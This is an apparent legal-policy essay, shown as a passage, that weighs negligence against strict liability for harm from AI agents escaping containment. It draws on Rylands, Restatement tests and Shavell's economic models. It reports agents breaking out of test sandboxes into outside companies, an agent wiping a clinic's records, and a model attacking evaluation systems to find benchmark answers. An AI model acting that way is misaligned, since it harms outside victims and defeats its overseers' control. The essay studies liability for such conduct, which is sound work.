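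Parliament has already done something similar for water. Under section 209 of the Water Industry Act 1991, a water company is liable for damage from an escape from its pipes "however caused", with no exception for vandals or unusual weather. The Act makes some large businesses, such as gas suppliers, bear their own losses. A statute on AI agents could likewise name the operators it covers, define the escape, and decide whether companies that can easily insure themselves should be able to claim.

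### Australia and India

Scottish law never accepted Rylands, and one Law Lord described the idea that it did as a "heresy". In Burnie Port Authority v General Jones (1994), the High Court of Australia absorbed the rule into negligence. A contractor's welding had started a fire that destroyed General Jones's frozen vegetables in the Authority's building. The majority found the tests of "dangerous substance" and "non-natural use" hopelessly uncertain, and believed that most claimants who could win under Rylands would also win in negligence.

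The Authority still had to pay, because the court held that an occupier who brings in a dangerous substance or activity cannot delegate its duty of care to a contractor. If an Australian court applied this rule to AI, a developer would be liable for careless work by the firm that built its sandbox. The Australian approach would therefore help victims of badly contained agents, but it would not help in the hardest case, where an agent escapes even though the firm and everyone else involved were careful.

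In M.C. Mehta v Union of India (1987), the Supreme Court of India adopted a stricter rule than Rylands. Oleum gas had leaked from a chemical plant in Delhi in December 1985, a year after the Bhopal disaster. The court held that an enterprise engaged in a hazardous or inherently dangerous activity must compensate everyone harmed by an accident in that activity, with none of the Rylands exceptions. It also said that larger and more prosperous enterprises should pay more, so that the award deters them.

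Under Mehta, an AI developer could not avoid liability by blaming a malicious stranger, and the victim would not need to own neighbouring land. But the court was concerned with industries that threaten people's health and safety. Its reasoning might cover an agent that interfered with a hospital's equipment, but probably not one that only deleted business records.

### Citron's reservoirs of data

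In *Reservoirs of Danger* (2007), the American law professor Danielle Citron applied Rylands to large computer databases of personal information, which she compared to the reservoirs of the industrial age. A database is useful to the company that keeps it, but a leak can expose many people to identity theft. Citron argued that negligence was a poor remedy because security technology was changing too fast for courts to work out how much care was enough, and because even careful companies would have some leaks. She therefore proposed holding companies strictly liable for leaks of the data they kept.

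Her argument about negligence applies at least as well to AI agents, since courts would have to judge safeguards that may be out of date by the time of trial. But her proposal treats the stored data as the dangerous thing. If the agent had copied the patient records and posted them online, the clinic would be like the owner of a burst reservoir and would owe its patients compensation, however careful it had been. The English rule would let the clinic plead the act of a stranger, at least if a human thief had taken the records. If an agent took them on its own initiative, the clinic would have to persuade a court that a machine can be a stranger, or blame the company that ran it.

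## Abnormally dangerous activities in American law

American judges developed Rylands v Fletcher into a broader doctrine that does not depend on neighbouring land. The Institute for Law & AI's *Insuring emerging risks* (2025) summarises the doctrine as making a person or company strictly liable for foreseeable harm from an unusual activity that stays highly risky even with reasonable care. Blasting with dynamite is the usual example. The doctrine might well cover the kind of test that led to the attack on Hugging Face, but it probably would not help the clinic against the logistics company.

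### The six factors and the two-part test

Each state has its own law on the subject, but most courts follow the Restatement (Second) of Torts, published in 1977. Section 520 lists six factors, which Henson (2024), in *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds*, applies to AI:

- a high degree of risk to other people, their land or their chattels (movable goods)
- a likelihood that any harm will be great
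- an inability to remove the risk by taking reasonable care
- the extent to which the activity is not in common usage
- the unsuitability of the place for the activity
- the extent to which the activity's dangers outweigh its value to the community

A claimant does not need all six factors, but one alone is not enough. Most courts first ask whether reasonable care would remove the danger. If it would, they apply negligence and usually do not consider the other factors. The claimant has to show only that a serious risk remains after all reasonable precautions, not that every conceivable precaution would have failed. A judge, not a jury, decides whether an activity is abnormally dangerous, so a ruling about one AI company would guide later cases in the same state.

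Section 20 of the Restatement (Third) replaces the six factors with two conditions. The activity must create "a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm" even when "all actors" take reasonable care, and it must not be "one of common usage". "All actors" includes the victims, so if ordinary passwords and software updates would keep agents out, a defendant can argue that the danger comes from other people's poor security. The clinic's weak password would support that argument, although OpenAI's agents also got deep into Hugging Face, a technology company with its own security staff.

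A Lewis & Clark Law School handout gives the example of a farmer who burns straw on his fields. Even with all reasonable precautions, such fires spread to neighbouring land about 10% of the time and do substantial damage. That risk is probably significant enough for strict liability, so the farmer's liability would depend on whether burning straw is common.

Nobody has a comparable figure for AI agents. Anthropic found break-ins at three organisations when it reviewed 141,006 test runs, or about one for every 47,000 runs. A court might consider the testing programme's total of three break-ins rather than this seemingly low rate per run. The rate also does not measure the risk that remains after reasonable care, because Anthropic and its contractor had wrongly believed the tests were closed off from the internet.

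### The fireworks display and the leaking tank car

On 4 July 1987 Pyrodyne was running a public fireworks display at a fairground in Washington State when a mortar fired a shell horizontally. The shell exploded near the crowd and injured Danny and Marion Klein, according to Quimbee's *Klein v. Pyrodyne Corp*. The Washington Supreme Court held the company strictly liable in *Klein v. Pyrodyne Corporation* (1991), although a concurring judge pointed out that no other state's courts had made such a rule for fireworks displays.

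The majority found four of the six factors present. A rocket can malfunction or go astray however careful the crew is, and the harm can be severe. Many people watch fireworks, but few put on public displays, which required a licence under state law, so the activity was not in common usage. The fairground was a suitable place and the display had some social value, but the court still held Pyrodyne strictly liable. It also considered that the explosion had destroyed the evidence of what went wrong. A victim of an AI agent could make a similar argument if nobody had kept the agent's logs.

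Pyrodyne tried to blame the manufacturer of the fireworks, but the court rejected this defence even assuming the manufacturer had been negligent, according to a textbook chapter hosted by Raritan Valley Community College. A third party's act would excuse Pyrodyne only if the act was unforeseeable in relation to the risk that the display created. As under Rylands, an AI company would have difficulty blaming an attacker who planted instructions on a web page.

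The leading case on the other side began in 1979, when American Cyanamid shipped 20,000 gallons of acrylonitrile, a toxic and flammable chemical, in a leased railway car. The car leaked in a freight yard near Chicago. Moran, in *Memorandum and Order*, put the spill at between 2,000 and 4,000 gallons and wrote that about 3,000 people were temporarily evacuated. The Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad, which owned the yard, had to pay for the clean-up and sued Cyanamid. The railroad won in the district court but lost the strict-liability claim on appeal in the Seventh Circuit's *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad Company v. American Cyanamid Company* (1990).

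In an opinion that is now standard reading in torts courses (Sykes 2007), Judge Richard Posner reasoned that the car leaked because somebody had failed to maintain or inspect it properly. Acrylonitrile does not corrode a sound valve, so ordinary care would have prevented the accident and negligence law could deal with it. Posner also held that abnormal danger is a property "not of substances, but of activities". The court therefore had to judge how dangerous it was for Cyanamid to ship the chemical by rail, not how poisonous the chemical was.

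Other judges have been more willing to apply the doctrine to chemicals. The Washington Court of Appeals has since held a man strictly liable over the handling of a chlorine tank. The court found the question difficult enough that it also ruled on the victim's other claims, in case the state's supreme court reversed its decision.

### Four descriptions of the activity

Whether a company is strictly liable could depend on how broadly the court describes its activity, and neither Restatement specifies how broad that description should be. Under Posner's approach, a claimant could not simply call a model dangerous, and would have to identify something the defendant did with it. The defendant will want to call that activity "software development", which is common and seldom hurts anyone, while the claimant will want to call it "letting hundreds of agents practise breaking into computers".

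| Activity | Uncommon? | Highly significant risk despite care? | Likely rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing software | No | Rarely | Negligence |
| Training a frontier model | Yes, though a defendant could dispute it | Disputed | Probably negligence |
| Testing an agent's hacking skills with its safeguards off | Yes | Plausible, if isolation is unreliable | Possibly strict liability |
| Running an agent for customers | Decreasingly | Depends on its abilities and permissions | Probably negligence |

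Millions of people write software, and most programs cannot injure anyone. Some software controls aircraft or medical equipment, but a court would probably regard flying the aircraft or treating the patient, rather than writing the software, as the relevant activity.

**Training a frontier model.** Few companies can afford to train a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, so training one is uncommon. A developer could still compare training to manufacturing acrylonitrile, because the product may be dangerous but the harm comes from what somebody later does with it. That comparison is weaker when agents in training act on live networks, as OpenAI's did on Hugging Face in May 2026.

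In *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, published by Tech Policy Press, Porcaro argues that testing advanced AI with few safeguards belongs in the same category as blasting and handling nuclear waste. Pointing out that the company could have left the safeguards on would not rebut this argument, because the test is meant to measure what the model can do without them, just as blasting requires explosives.

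Guille v Swan (1822) also helps the claimant. A balloonist came down by accident in a New York vegetable garden, and a crowd trampled the plants as it rushed to help him. The court held him liable for all the damage, including what the crowd did. He could choose to go up but had little control over where he landed. A company that gives an agent a goal and lets it work out how to reach it is in a similar position.

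The defendant's best argument is that the test requires a model without safeguards but not an internet connection. If complete isolation would contain the agents at reasonable cost, an escape is like the leaking tank car, and negligence liability is enough. The warnings that OpenAI missed before the July attack partly support this view, but the agents got out through a software flaw that OpenAI may have had no reason to know about. To win in strict liability, a claimant would need evidence that agents escape even from well-built, closely watched sandboxes.

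The suitability of the place, a factor only in the older test, could help the claimant if a court treated the network as the place. Testing an AI agent's hacking skills on a machine with a route to the internet would then resemble blasting in a city rather than at a remote mine. Henson would drop this factor for AI because physical location has little to do with the risk.

**Running an agent for customers.** An activity is in common usage under the Restatement (Second) if many people in the community customarily carry it on. Running office agents may already qualify. The logistics company's agent also had an ordinary task, and a list of approved addresses would have kept it off the clinic's server. Both tests therefore point to negligence rather than strict liability. The result might be different for a company that sold agents for probing other firms' defences.

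### Weil on frontier models

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil (2024) proposes treating the training and deployment of advanced AI as abnormally dangerous activities. He says they are clearly not in common usage because they need enormous computing resources. He finds it harder to determine whether a highly significant risk remains after reasonable care, but believes the evidence supports that it does, since nobody yet knows how to ensure that a powerful model does what its developers intend.

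In an online exchange about the article, Weil objected to a critic's claim that Weil himself thought it "super unlikely" that advanced AI would fit the doctrine. But the passages he quoted in reply describe strict liability for software development as a "significant extension" of existing law and not the likely outcome of applying it mechanically. He maintains that the extension would be consistent with the doctrine's purpose.

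Weil's point about common usage is also open to challenge. A comment to section 20 of the Restatement (Third) explains that an activity can be in common usage even if only one company carries it on. For example, one company may run all the electric wires in a town, but they reach almost every home. An AI company could make the same argument about a model that millions of people use every day. Weil's best reply would be that customers are connected to the finished service, not to the training or to tests of unreleased models. The outcome in Klein supports him, since watching fireworks did not make spectators participants in setting them off.

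Strict liability also covers only the kind of harm that makes the activity abnormally dangerous. In Foster v Preston Mill (1954), blasting frightened mother mink on a farm more than two miles away, and they killed their young. The farmer could not recover in strict liability, because blasting is abnormally dangerous due to the risk of flying debris and violent shaking, not the risk of frightening animals.

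Weil's argument rests mainly on the danger of catastrophe, including human extinction. If a court accepted it on that basis, the logistics company or the developer could reply that deleted patient records are not the kind of harm that makes frontier AI abnormally dangerous. The clinic would have to describe the danger more generally, as the risk that a capable agent will pursue its task by means that nobody authorised. That description reasonably fits what happened, but the risk it describes is less frightening, and a court might not find it "highly significant".

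### Henson's revised test

Henson tests the doctrine on a program that American hospitals use to select patients for extra care. In a 2019 study, Obermeyer and colleagues found that the program favoured white patients over Black patients who were sicker, because it predicted the cost of treatment instead of the need for it. When the researchers and the manufacturer changed what the program predicted, the bias fell by 84%. Henson treats the remaining 16% as a risk that reasonable care cannot remove. She concludes that three of the six factors favour strict liability: the degree of risk, the severity of the harm and the failure of reasonable care to prevent it.

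Henson's example does not show that care was insufficient. The 84% is what one change achieved, and more care might have achieved more. Henson accepts that a court might find the harm foreseeable, because cost is a poor stand-in for medical need. A victim might then be able to win in negligence.

Common usage is an obvious problem for her argument because programs of this type assess roughly 200 million Americans a year. She answers that people cannot accept a risk they do not know about, and cites a Pew survey in which only 30% of Americans could identify all six examples of everyday AI. This answers one justification for the common-usage rule, that familiarity shows public consent, but hospitals still use the programs widely.

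Henson would therefore remove common usage from the test for AI, and she cites aviation as precedent. Under the Restatement (Second), the operator of an aircraft is strictly liable for damage on the ground even though flying is common, partly because people on the ground cannot protect themselves. The clinic was just as exposed to other companies' agents. But not all courts have accepted this rule; the Washington Supreme Court rejected it in Crosby v Cox Aircraft in 1987. Even if judges had imposed strict liability on the first AI agents, they might have returned to negligence as agents became safer and more familiar.

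Henson would also add a new factor, the inability to foresee the harm even with reasonable care. This conflicts with section 20, which requires a foreseeable risk. It would also make strict liability claims harder for victims of escaped agents, because each published escape makes the next one easier to foresee, and under Henson's test a court is less likely to impose strict liability for foreseeable harm. Her approach suits a program that fails in a way nobody imagined. But companies now know that agents may break into other people's computers, and section 20 gives victims of those break-ins a better basis for a claim.

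### Desai and the objections to a special rule for AI

Deven Desai of the Georgia Institute of Technology argued for strict liability in The Conversation in November 2026. *The Legal Standard of "Strict Liability" Could Help Rein in AI* (2026) presents it as a way to shift risk from society to the companies that seek vast revenues from AI. The Restatement (Second) rests on the same idea, requiring an abnormally dangerous enterprise to "pay its way". But many profitable businesses impose risks on strangers and are liable only for negligence. A court would still have to find that the risk from AI was abnormal and that care could not remove it.

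An article in Lawfare objects to focusing on the danger of the technology at all. It argues that strict liability and comparisons with wild animals draw attention away from the people who build and manage AI systems, whereas negligence puts their decisions under scrutiny. This objection has some force for the July attack, where the missed warnings were important, but less when people made reasonable decisions and the agent escaped anyway.

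*Untangling AI Liability* (Abraham and Sharkey, 2026) argues that different uses of AI call for different rules, with negligence for some, product liability or strict liability for others, and legislation where those do not work. This approach fits the doctrine well. A court could impose strict liability for hacking tests and apply negligence to office agents without deciding whether AI in general is abnormally dangerous, just as Posner did not have to decide whether chemicals in general are.

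### Physical harm

Even if a court accepted one of these arguments, it might have to dismiss a claim because of the type of loss. Section 20 covers only physical harm, which means injury to people or damage to land or tangible goods. The older test likewise refers to people, land and chattels. Software companies have long benefited from such limits. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* describes an implicit "liability wall" around software, which exists because most tort liability concerns harm in the physical world.

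Most of the harm from escaped agents so far has been to data and computer systems. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) describes an attack in May on RubyGems, a library of software packages. The attack involved hundreds of packages and forced the site to suspend new registrations. Independent researchers have linked it to OpenAI's agents, and OpenAI says it is investigating. The law firm also mentions more than 16,500 scans directed at the United Nations. Such incidents can cause large losses in staff time and business without damaging any equipment.

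The clinic would argue that the agent damaged its disk, which is a tangible object. American courts have disagreed about similar arguments in insurance cases. In 2000, a federal court in Arizona held that a computer company had suffered physical damage when a power cut wiped the programming from its machines. In 2003, a federal appeals court held that data and software are not tangible property. Neither case decided what counts as physical harm in tort, but the clinic would cite the Arizona decision and the logistics company would cite the 2003 decision.

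The activity itself must also create a highly significant risk of physical harm, so proving that the disk was damaged would not be enough. An agent that can enter hospital systems or shut down equipment could create such a risk, even if its first victim lost only files. The clinic could point out that missing patient records can lead to dangerous treatment. But if the agent's worst likely mistake is to run up someone's computing bill, the claim fails even if the disk was damaged.

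Henson would not extend strict liability to purely economic losses. That would leave Hugging Face without a claim for the cost of investigating the July attack, unless it could show damage to its servers.

### No ruling so far

As of mid-November 2026, no American court appears to have decided whether developing, testing or running AI is an abnormally dangerous activity. The closest decisions concern product liability. Mondaq's *AI Product Liability* reports that in Garcia v Character Technologies, a case over the suicide of a 14-year-old boy, a court treated a chatbot app as a product and allowed a strict-liability claim to proceed. That claim depends on a defect in something the company supplied to the public, so it offers little guidance on an agent that escapes during an internal test.

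Claimants who can allege a defect have had little reason to test the broader doctrine. *How Will Courts Address Potential Liability Against AI Companies?* (Stone, 2026) lists the claims in St. Clair v X.AI, a case about sexualised images. They include three kinds of strict product liability but not abnormally dangerous activity. If an unreleased agent attacked a business's systems, the business would have a better reason to try that claim. Porcaro expects a court to face the question eventually.

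The law professor Ryan Calo told Axios in *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law, though he qualified the prediction. Klein shows that a court can treat an activity as abnormally dangerous without a precedent from another state. But Klein concerned fireworks, which closely resemble blasting, and courts have no comparably close precedent for software.

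Some campaigners would rather have legislatures settle the matter. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) offers states a model bill that would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophes. The institute says the law has always treated risks such as mass casualties and crippled infrastructure as abnormally dangerous. The bill would not cover the clinic's $200,000 loss, because that loss is not a catastrophe.

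Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026. According to Dickinson Wright, it could expose the builders of agents and the businesses that run them to civil and criminal liability when the agents hack someone. A statute directed at hacking could let victims recover for lost data and interrupted business without courts having to decide whether a wiped disk is physical harm.

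## The argument for strict liability, premise by premise

None of the three older rules clearly covers an escaped agent, so supporters of strict liability need to show that extending one of them, or passing a new statute, would do more good than harm. Their case depends on five premises:

1. Agents remain seriously dangerous to outsiders even when operators take reasonable care.
2. Victims can neither prove fault nor protect themselves well.
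3. Operators are best placed to reduce the risk and to decide how much of it to run.
4. Damages will come out of the operator's pocket.
5. The rule will save more in accidents than it costs in lost benefits.

There is also an argument from fairness, which does not depend on how companies respond to the threat of paying.

### Risk that remains after reasonable care

Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asks whether negligence is adequate if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk to third parties. The case for changing the law is much weaker if care can eliminate that risk.

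Agents from several developers have now tried to escape. *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* (Scarcella and Merken, 2026) reports that a Meta model also breached a company during cybersecurity testing. Porcaro's article for Tech Policy Press describes a model at the UK's AI Security Institute that tried to break into the institute's evaluation systems to find the answers to an impossible benchmark.

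A sceptic can reply that these incidents show that agents try to escape, but not that they can escape from careful operators. Anthropic had misjudged how well it had isolated its agents, and OpenAI had missed warnings. But OpenAI may have had no reason to know about the flaw its agents used, and Weil, in *Who should be responsible for OpenAI’s hack of Hugging Face?*, doubts that it was unreasonable for OpenAI to relax the models' safeguards, given what it knew and the benefits of testing a less constrained model. Nobody has measured how often agents escape from careful operators, so the premise is plausible but unproven.

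Uncertainty about how reliably care prevents escapes weakens the case for strict liability less than it seems to. A careful operator will rarely have to pay under strict liability if care prevents nearly all escapes. But if care often fails, a negligence rule leaves the victims of careful operators without compensation.

### Proving fault

To win a negligence claim, a victim must first establish what counts as reasonable care in training, testing and containing a frontier model. Weil points out that developers cannot verify whether a model is aligned, that is, whether it reliably does what they intend. He thinks fault would be hard to prove even for the attack on Hugging Face, which he regards as an unusually favourable case for a plaintiff because OpenAI had identified itself, had described its weakened safeguards in a blog post and could afford to pay.

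In *Liability for AI Agents*, Herbosch (2025) disputes the common view that opaque and unpredictable models make existing liability rules inadequate. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Axios that if a self-driving car runs a red light, for example, a court can infer fault from the circumstances without examining the car's data.

*Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) points to an old doctrine that works this way. Under *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), a court presumes negligence if the accident is of a kind that ordinarily happens only through negligence. The doctrine helped victims of sudden acceleration in Toyota cars in the 2010s, when a federal court let their litigation proceed even though the plaintiff's expert could not identify the precise software bug.

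The clinic could use the same doctrine, *res ipsa loquitur*, but only if agents seldom escape from careful operators. The more often they do, the weaker an escape becomes as evidence of carelessness. Critics therefore cannot rely on the doctrine in the cases that most worry supporters of strict liability, where agents often escape despite the operator's care.

Dickinson also describes a compromise by Mihailis Diamantis, under which an AI system counts as reasonable if it causes less harm than the weighted average for all the people and AI systems that do the same task. The clinic could then argue about break-in rates instead of the company's internal decisions. But even a company running a million agents would owe nothing for their break-ins if the agents were safer than average.

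### Victims' own security

The clinic could have chosen a better password, and a rule that paid victims regardless of their security would encourage carelessness. In *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980), Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, mathematically compared the incentives that each rule gives to injurers and victims. He distinguished between how carefully people act and how much of the activity they undertake.

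Under negligence, victims bear the losses that careful injurers cause, so they have good reason both to take precautions and to limit their exposure. Injurers have no such reason to limit their activity. Strict liability gives injurers that reason but removes it for victims, who will still take precautions if careless victims lose their claims. No liability rule based on care and harm can solve both problems at once, because that would require each side to bear the whole loss. Shavell describes the choice as one of "the lesser of two evils", and it depends on whose activity most needs limiting.

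In the clinic's case, reducing the operator's activity is clearly more useful than reducing the clinic's, because society gains little if clinics keep fewer records on computers. Shavell notices the same pattern in the law on wild animals and ultrahazardous activities, where one side does something distinctive and risky while the other goes about ordinary life.

Computer owners can do more to protect themselves than people living near a blasting site, which is a good reason to keep the defence that applies when the victim was careless. But this doesn't mean computer owners should carry the main burden. If a million organisations each spent an extra $100 a year on security against agents, they would spend $100 million a year in total, and Hugging Face's experience suggests that persistent agents would still get past some of their security measures.

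Dickinson thinks private insurance bought by potential victims is the more efficient way to cover losses that are nobody's fault. Such insurance would pay for the clinic's records, but it would give the logistics company no reason to run fewer agents, because the clinic would bear the cost through its premiums.

### Care and the amount of activity

Suppose a developer wants to spend a year testing its agents' hacking skills, and a serious escape would cause $300 million in harm to outsiders. The developer can run the tests with no special containment, with basic containment such as an isolated network, or with full containment at a separate site with constant monitoring.

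| Containment | Yearly cost | Yearly chance of the harm | Expected harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 5% | $15m | $15m |
| Basic | $2m | 2% | $6m | $8m |
| Full | $6m | 1% | $3m | $9m |

The best level of care, x, is the one that minimises

x + p(x) × h

where x is the money spent on containment, p(x) is the chance of an escape at that level of spending, and h is the harm. Basic containment is best. Full containment would prevent another $3 million of expected harm but cost another $4 million, so a court that applied the negligence test correctly would not require it.

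Suppose the tests earn the developer $5 million a year. Under negligence, it spends $2 million on basic containment, owes nothing if the agents escape anyway, and makes $3 million. Outsiders bear $6 million of expected harm. Under strict liability, the developer would bear both the containment cost and the expected harm, $8 million in total, so it cancels the tests. This is efficient, because the tests cost society $3 million more than they earn.

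Shavell proved the general version of this result. If only the injurer can affect the risk, strict liability leads the injurer to choose both the right care and the right amount of activity, whereas negligence controls only care. As *Negligence and Insufficient Activity* explains, courts ask whether a driver was speeding, not whether he drove more miles than his journeys were worth. Similarly, a court might examine how Anthropic isolated its 141,006 test runs, but would probably not rule that 100,000 would have been enough.

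Courts could partly correct for this by demanding more care than would otherwise be efficient. If they required full containment, the developer would cancel the tests rather than spend $6 million to earn $5 million. But a developer earning $8.5 million would go ahead with full containment, at a total cost of $9 million, even though its tests would have been worthwhile with basic containment. Strict liability leads both developers to make the efficient choice without the court needing to know what either earns.

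Strict liability also rewards precautions that courts would not think to require. Shavell gives research into safety technology as an example. If the standard of care does not cover such research, a company that only has to meet the standard will do too little of it. In an interview, AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil says that governments do not yet know which steps would make a model safe, so he wants liability to make the companies that employ most of the experts look for them. A developer might, for instance, decide to wait six months for better tools. Weil says in a summary of his proposal that negligence law does not count simply not building or deploying a system as a reasonable precaution.

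In 1980, Rizzo reached the same conclusion as Shavell for a different reason. According to *The Economics of Strict Liability*, a summary of his article, he preferred strict liability because he thought efficiency was an impossible goal for tort law in a world of changing technology. His doubts apply to operators too, because a company that cannot estimate its risks will not balance them well under any rule. Still, a company usually knows more about its own models than a judge does.

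The argument does not require the activity to be rare. Shavell (2018), in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, criticises courts for insisting on that condition.

### Operators that cannot pay

If the developer has only $50 million, it will treat an accident that does $300 million of harm as one that costs $50 million. A company that cannot pay all the damages a court could award is called judgment-proof.

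Under strict liability, the developer's expected cost is now 5% of $50 million, or $2.5 million, with no containment, and $2 million plus 2% of $50 million, or $3 million, with basic containment. The developer therefore chooses no containment. Under negligence, a developer that uses basic containment owes no damages, so its total cost is $2 million. This is less than the $2.5 million it would expect to pay without containment, so it takes care. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) explains that negligence gives the stronger incentive here because proper care removes liability completely, whereas under strict liability it only makes liability less likely.

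Victims as a group are then worse off under strict liability, even though they have a better claim. They suffer $15 million of expected harm a year and recover $2.5 million, so $12.5 million goes uncompensated. Under negligence they recover nothing, but their expected harm is $6 million.

The same sums give the developer's choice at any level of wealth:

| Developer's assets | Under strict liability | Under negligence |
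|---|---|---|
| Below $40m | Tests with no containment | Tests with no containment |
| $40m to about $67m | Tests with no containment | Tests with basic containment |
| About $67m to $150m | Tests with basic containment | Tests with basic containment |
| Above $150m | Cancels the tests | Tests with basic containment |

In this example, strict liability does worse than negligence only when the developer's ability to pay falls within a fairly narrow range. It gives the ideal result if the developer can pay for at least half the possible harm. The range matters because a small company can now run a powerful agent.

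The threat of damages also weakens when victims can't trace an escape to its developer, or when the developer underestimates the risk. A rich developer would take as little care as the one with $50 million if victims could trace only one escape in six to it, or if it believed the risk was a sixth of its true size.

Economists disagree about how general Shavell's result is. His model treats care as effort that does not reduce the injurer's wealth. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* finds that strict liability can produce more care than negligence if care costs money, because victims cannot claim money already spent on care. This makes little difference to the developer with $50 million. If it spends $2 million on containment, it has $48 million left to lose and an expected cost of $2.96 million, still more than the $2.5 million it faces with no containment. *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment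 Proof Injurers* (Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, 2005) also challenges the view that negligence copes better with defendants who cannot pay or whom victims do not sue. It argues that negligence may produce less care than strict liability in more realistic models.

The usual remedy is compulsory insurance. A simpler one is to require every operator to hold a minimum amount of assets, but a $300 million minimum would shut out a developer with $50 million whose tests earned $20 million a year, even though that is $12 million more than their total cost. Regulators could instead require basic containment. Combined with strict liability, this would prevent the worst carelessness and let victims claim whatever the developer had. But it would not stop tests whose total cost exceeds their earnings, because the developer would still face only $3 million of costs on tests that earn $5 million. Shavell (2005)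 notes that judgment-proof parties engage in harmful activities too often as well as too carelessly.

No company could pay for the worst outcomes, and Weil believes most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes that could not feasibly be compensated. He would therefore add punitive damages, which go beyond the victim's loss, to claims over smaller accidents that could have gone much worse. If an escape that did modest damage had a one in 10,000 chance of killing a million people, the expected toll would be 100 deaths. American regulators value a life at about $10 million, so that comes to $1 billion, which courts would spread across the cases where victims can collect.

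This would require a change in the law, since American courts now award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and the Constitution limits their size. Juries would also have to estimate a risk that experts dispute. Weil told AXRP that the estimates need only be free of systematic bias, because errors in both directions would cancel out. But jurors who have just heard how a company's agents escaped its control seem unlikely to make unbiased estimates. A $1 billion award also gives a company that can pay only $50 million no more incentive to prevent harm than a $50 million award would.

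### Hidden incidents

Strict liability and negligence both give companies reasons to conceal information. In a negligence case, a company's internal warnings are evidence against it. LASST's suit against OpenAI also depends on what the company knew, though it is not a negligence claim. A company that investigates less has fewer warnings to explain in court. *We should push for no fault liability*, a July 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, argues that liability without fault avoids this problem because a company would have to pay regardless of what it knew, and would benefit from learning more about its risks.

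That is an advantage, but strict liability also gives companies more reason to hide the escape itself. Hugging Face could not identify the model that attacked it, and learned whose it was only because OpenAI came forward. Under negligence, a careful company can admit to an escape and still win in court, whereas under strict liability the admission would settle most of the case against it.

Suppose the developer faces a $300 million claim if it reports the escape, and victims have a one in six chance of identifying it if it stays silent. Silence reduces its expected liability to $50 million. A strict-liability statute would therefore need a duty to report escapes, with penalties for concealment large enough to outweigh that saving. Reporting duties would help under negligence too. More than a dozen state attorneys general have asked OpenAI to preserve documents about the July attack, according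 to Axios, but such requests can protect evidence only after someone knows which company to ask.

### Lost public benefits

Cancelling the developer's tests made sense on the assumption that the $5 million they earned was their whole value. Suppose other companies also learn from the tests how to defend their networks, and that this is worth $10 million to people who pay the developer nothing. The tests are then worth $15 million and cost $8 million, so they should go ahead. Strict liability would stop them, and society would lose $7 million, while a negligence rule would let them continue.

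This is a stronger objection than the complaint that liability discourages innovation. If companies must pay for accidents, they will charge more and sell less, but the sales they lose are those that customers valued at less than the full cost. Shavell illustrates this with taxi fares, which are too low when drivers do not pay for the pedestrians they injure. Benefits to outsiders are different because the company cannot charge for them.

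Safety tests are the most obvious activity with such benefits. If the rule covered escapes during testing but not after release, a developer could reduce its liability by skipping the tests and selling the model. The rule should therefore cover both stages, so that a test that reveals a dangerous tendency also saves the developer from future claims. Where tests mainly help the public, a government could pay for them or share the cost of accidents. Either would be better than leaving the cost with whichever clinic the agents happened to reach.

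Strict liability might also increase the total cost of litigation, because more victims would sue, even though each case would be simpler without an argument about fault. Shavell's 1980 article deliberately leaves out legal costs, fairness, and who can best bear a risk, so it does not show that strict liability is better overall. Shavell admitted that the article did not explain why negligence remained the dominant rule in Western legal systems.

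### Fairness to outside victims

George Fletcher argued in 1972 that strict liability is appropriate when one party imposes a risk on another and does not face a similar risk from them in return. This argument supports the clinic's claim as long as the clinic does not run similar agents itself.

Weil also compares agents with employees. If a member of OpenAI's staff had broken into Hugging Face to cheat on an internal exercise, the company would have been vicariously liable. It seems unfair that a company can avoid this liability by giving the work to an agent, since the victim's loss is the same.

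An employer's liability has limits. Weil notes that a nightclub must pay if its bouncer breaks a customer's arm while working the door too roughly, but not if he leaves his post to attack a romantic rival. If the law treated agents like employees, a company would be liable for harm caused by an agent that pursued its task by unlawful means, but probably not by one that pursued a goal of its own. That would leave victims without a claim in the cases that most worry AI safety researchers. Strict liability for escapes would cover those cases too, and courts would not have to determine what the agent was trying to do.

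Dickinson disagrees about fairness, arguing that accident victims are entitled to compensation only if somebody has wronged them. But when a careful company's agent wipes a careful clinic's files, one of two blameless parties has to bear the loss. Only the company chose to take the risk, which is a reason to make it pay, even though that can seem harsh. The Straits Times' *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?* reports that Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, has called for a way to hold companies accountable for such mistakes.

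### Critics who trust existing law to adapt

Dickinson mainly objects to legislation written for a particular technology. He thinks such laws age badly and give large companies a chance to shape the rules in their own favour. His examples include early elevator laws. New York barred women from operating elevators before seven in the morning, and Minnesota required operators to have licences, but only in cities of more than 50,000 people.

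Dickinson's history is a good warning against a statute that prescribes how to build a sandbox, but a weaker argument against strict liability, which leaves the choice of precautions to the operator. He lists strict liability among the options existing law already offers, and considers it viable for AI systems that physically injure users or bystanders. *Rethinking Robot Liability* (2026) objects more specifically to "across-the-board strict liability" for harm from AI. That objection has force against a rule for every chatbot and office program, since many of them pose little danger that ordinary care would not prevent, but it has less force against a rule limited to agents that escape.

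Letting judges develop the law case by case also causes delay, because a court can announce a rule only after somebody has suffered harm and sued. Hugging Face has chosen not to sue. Weil wants legislatures to act before the first suitable case, because a developer deciding today how to contain its agents will respond only to liability it expects to face.

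## Whether the developer or the deployer should be liable

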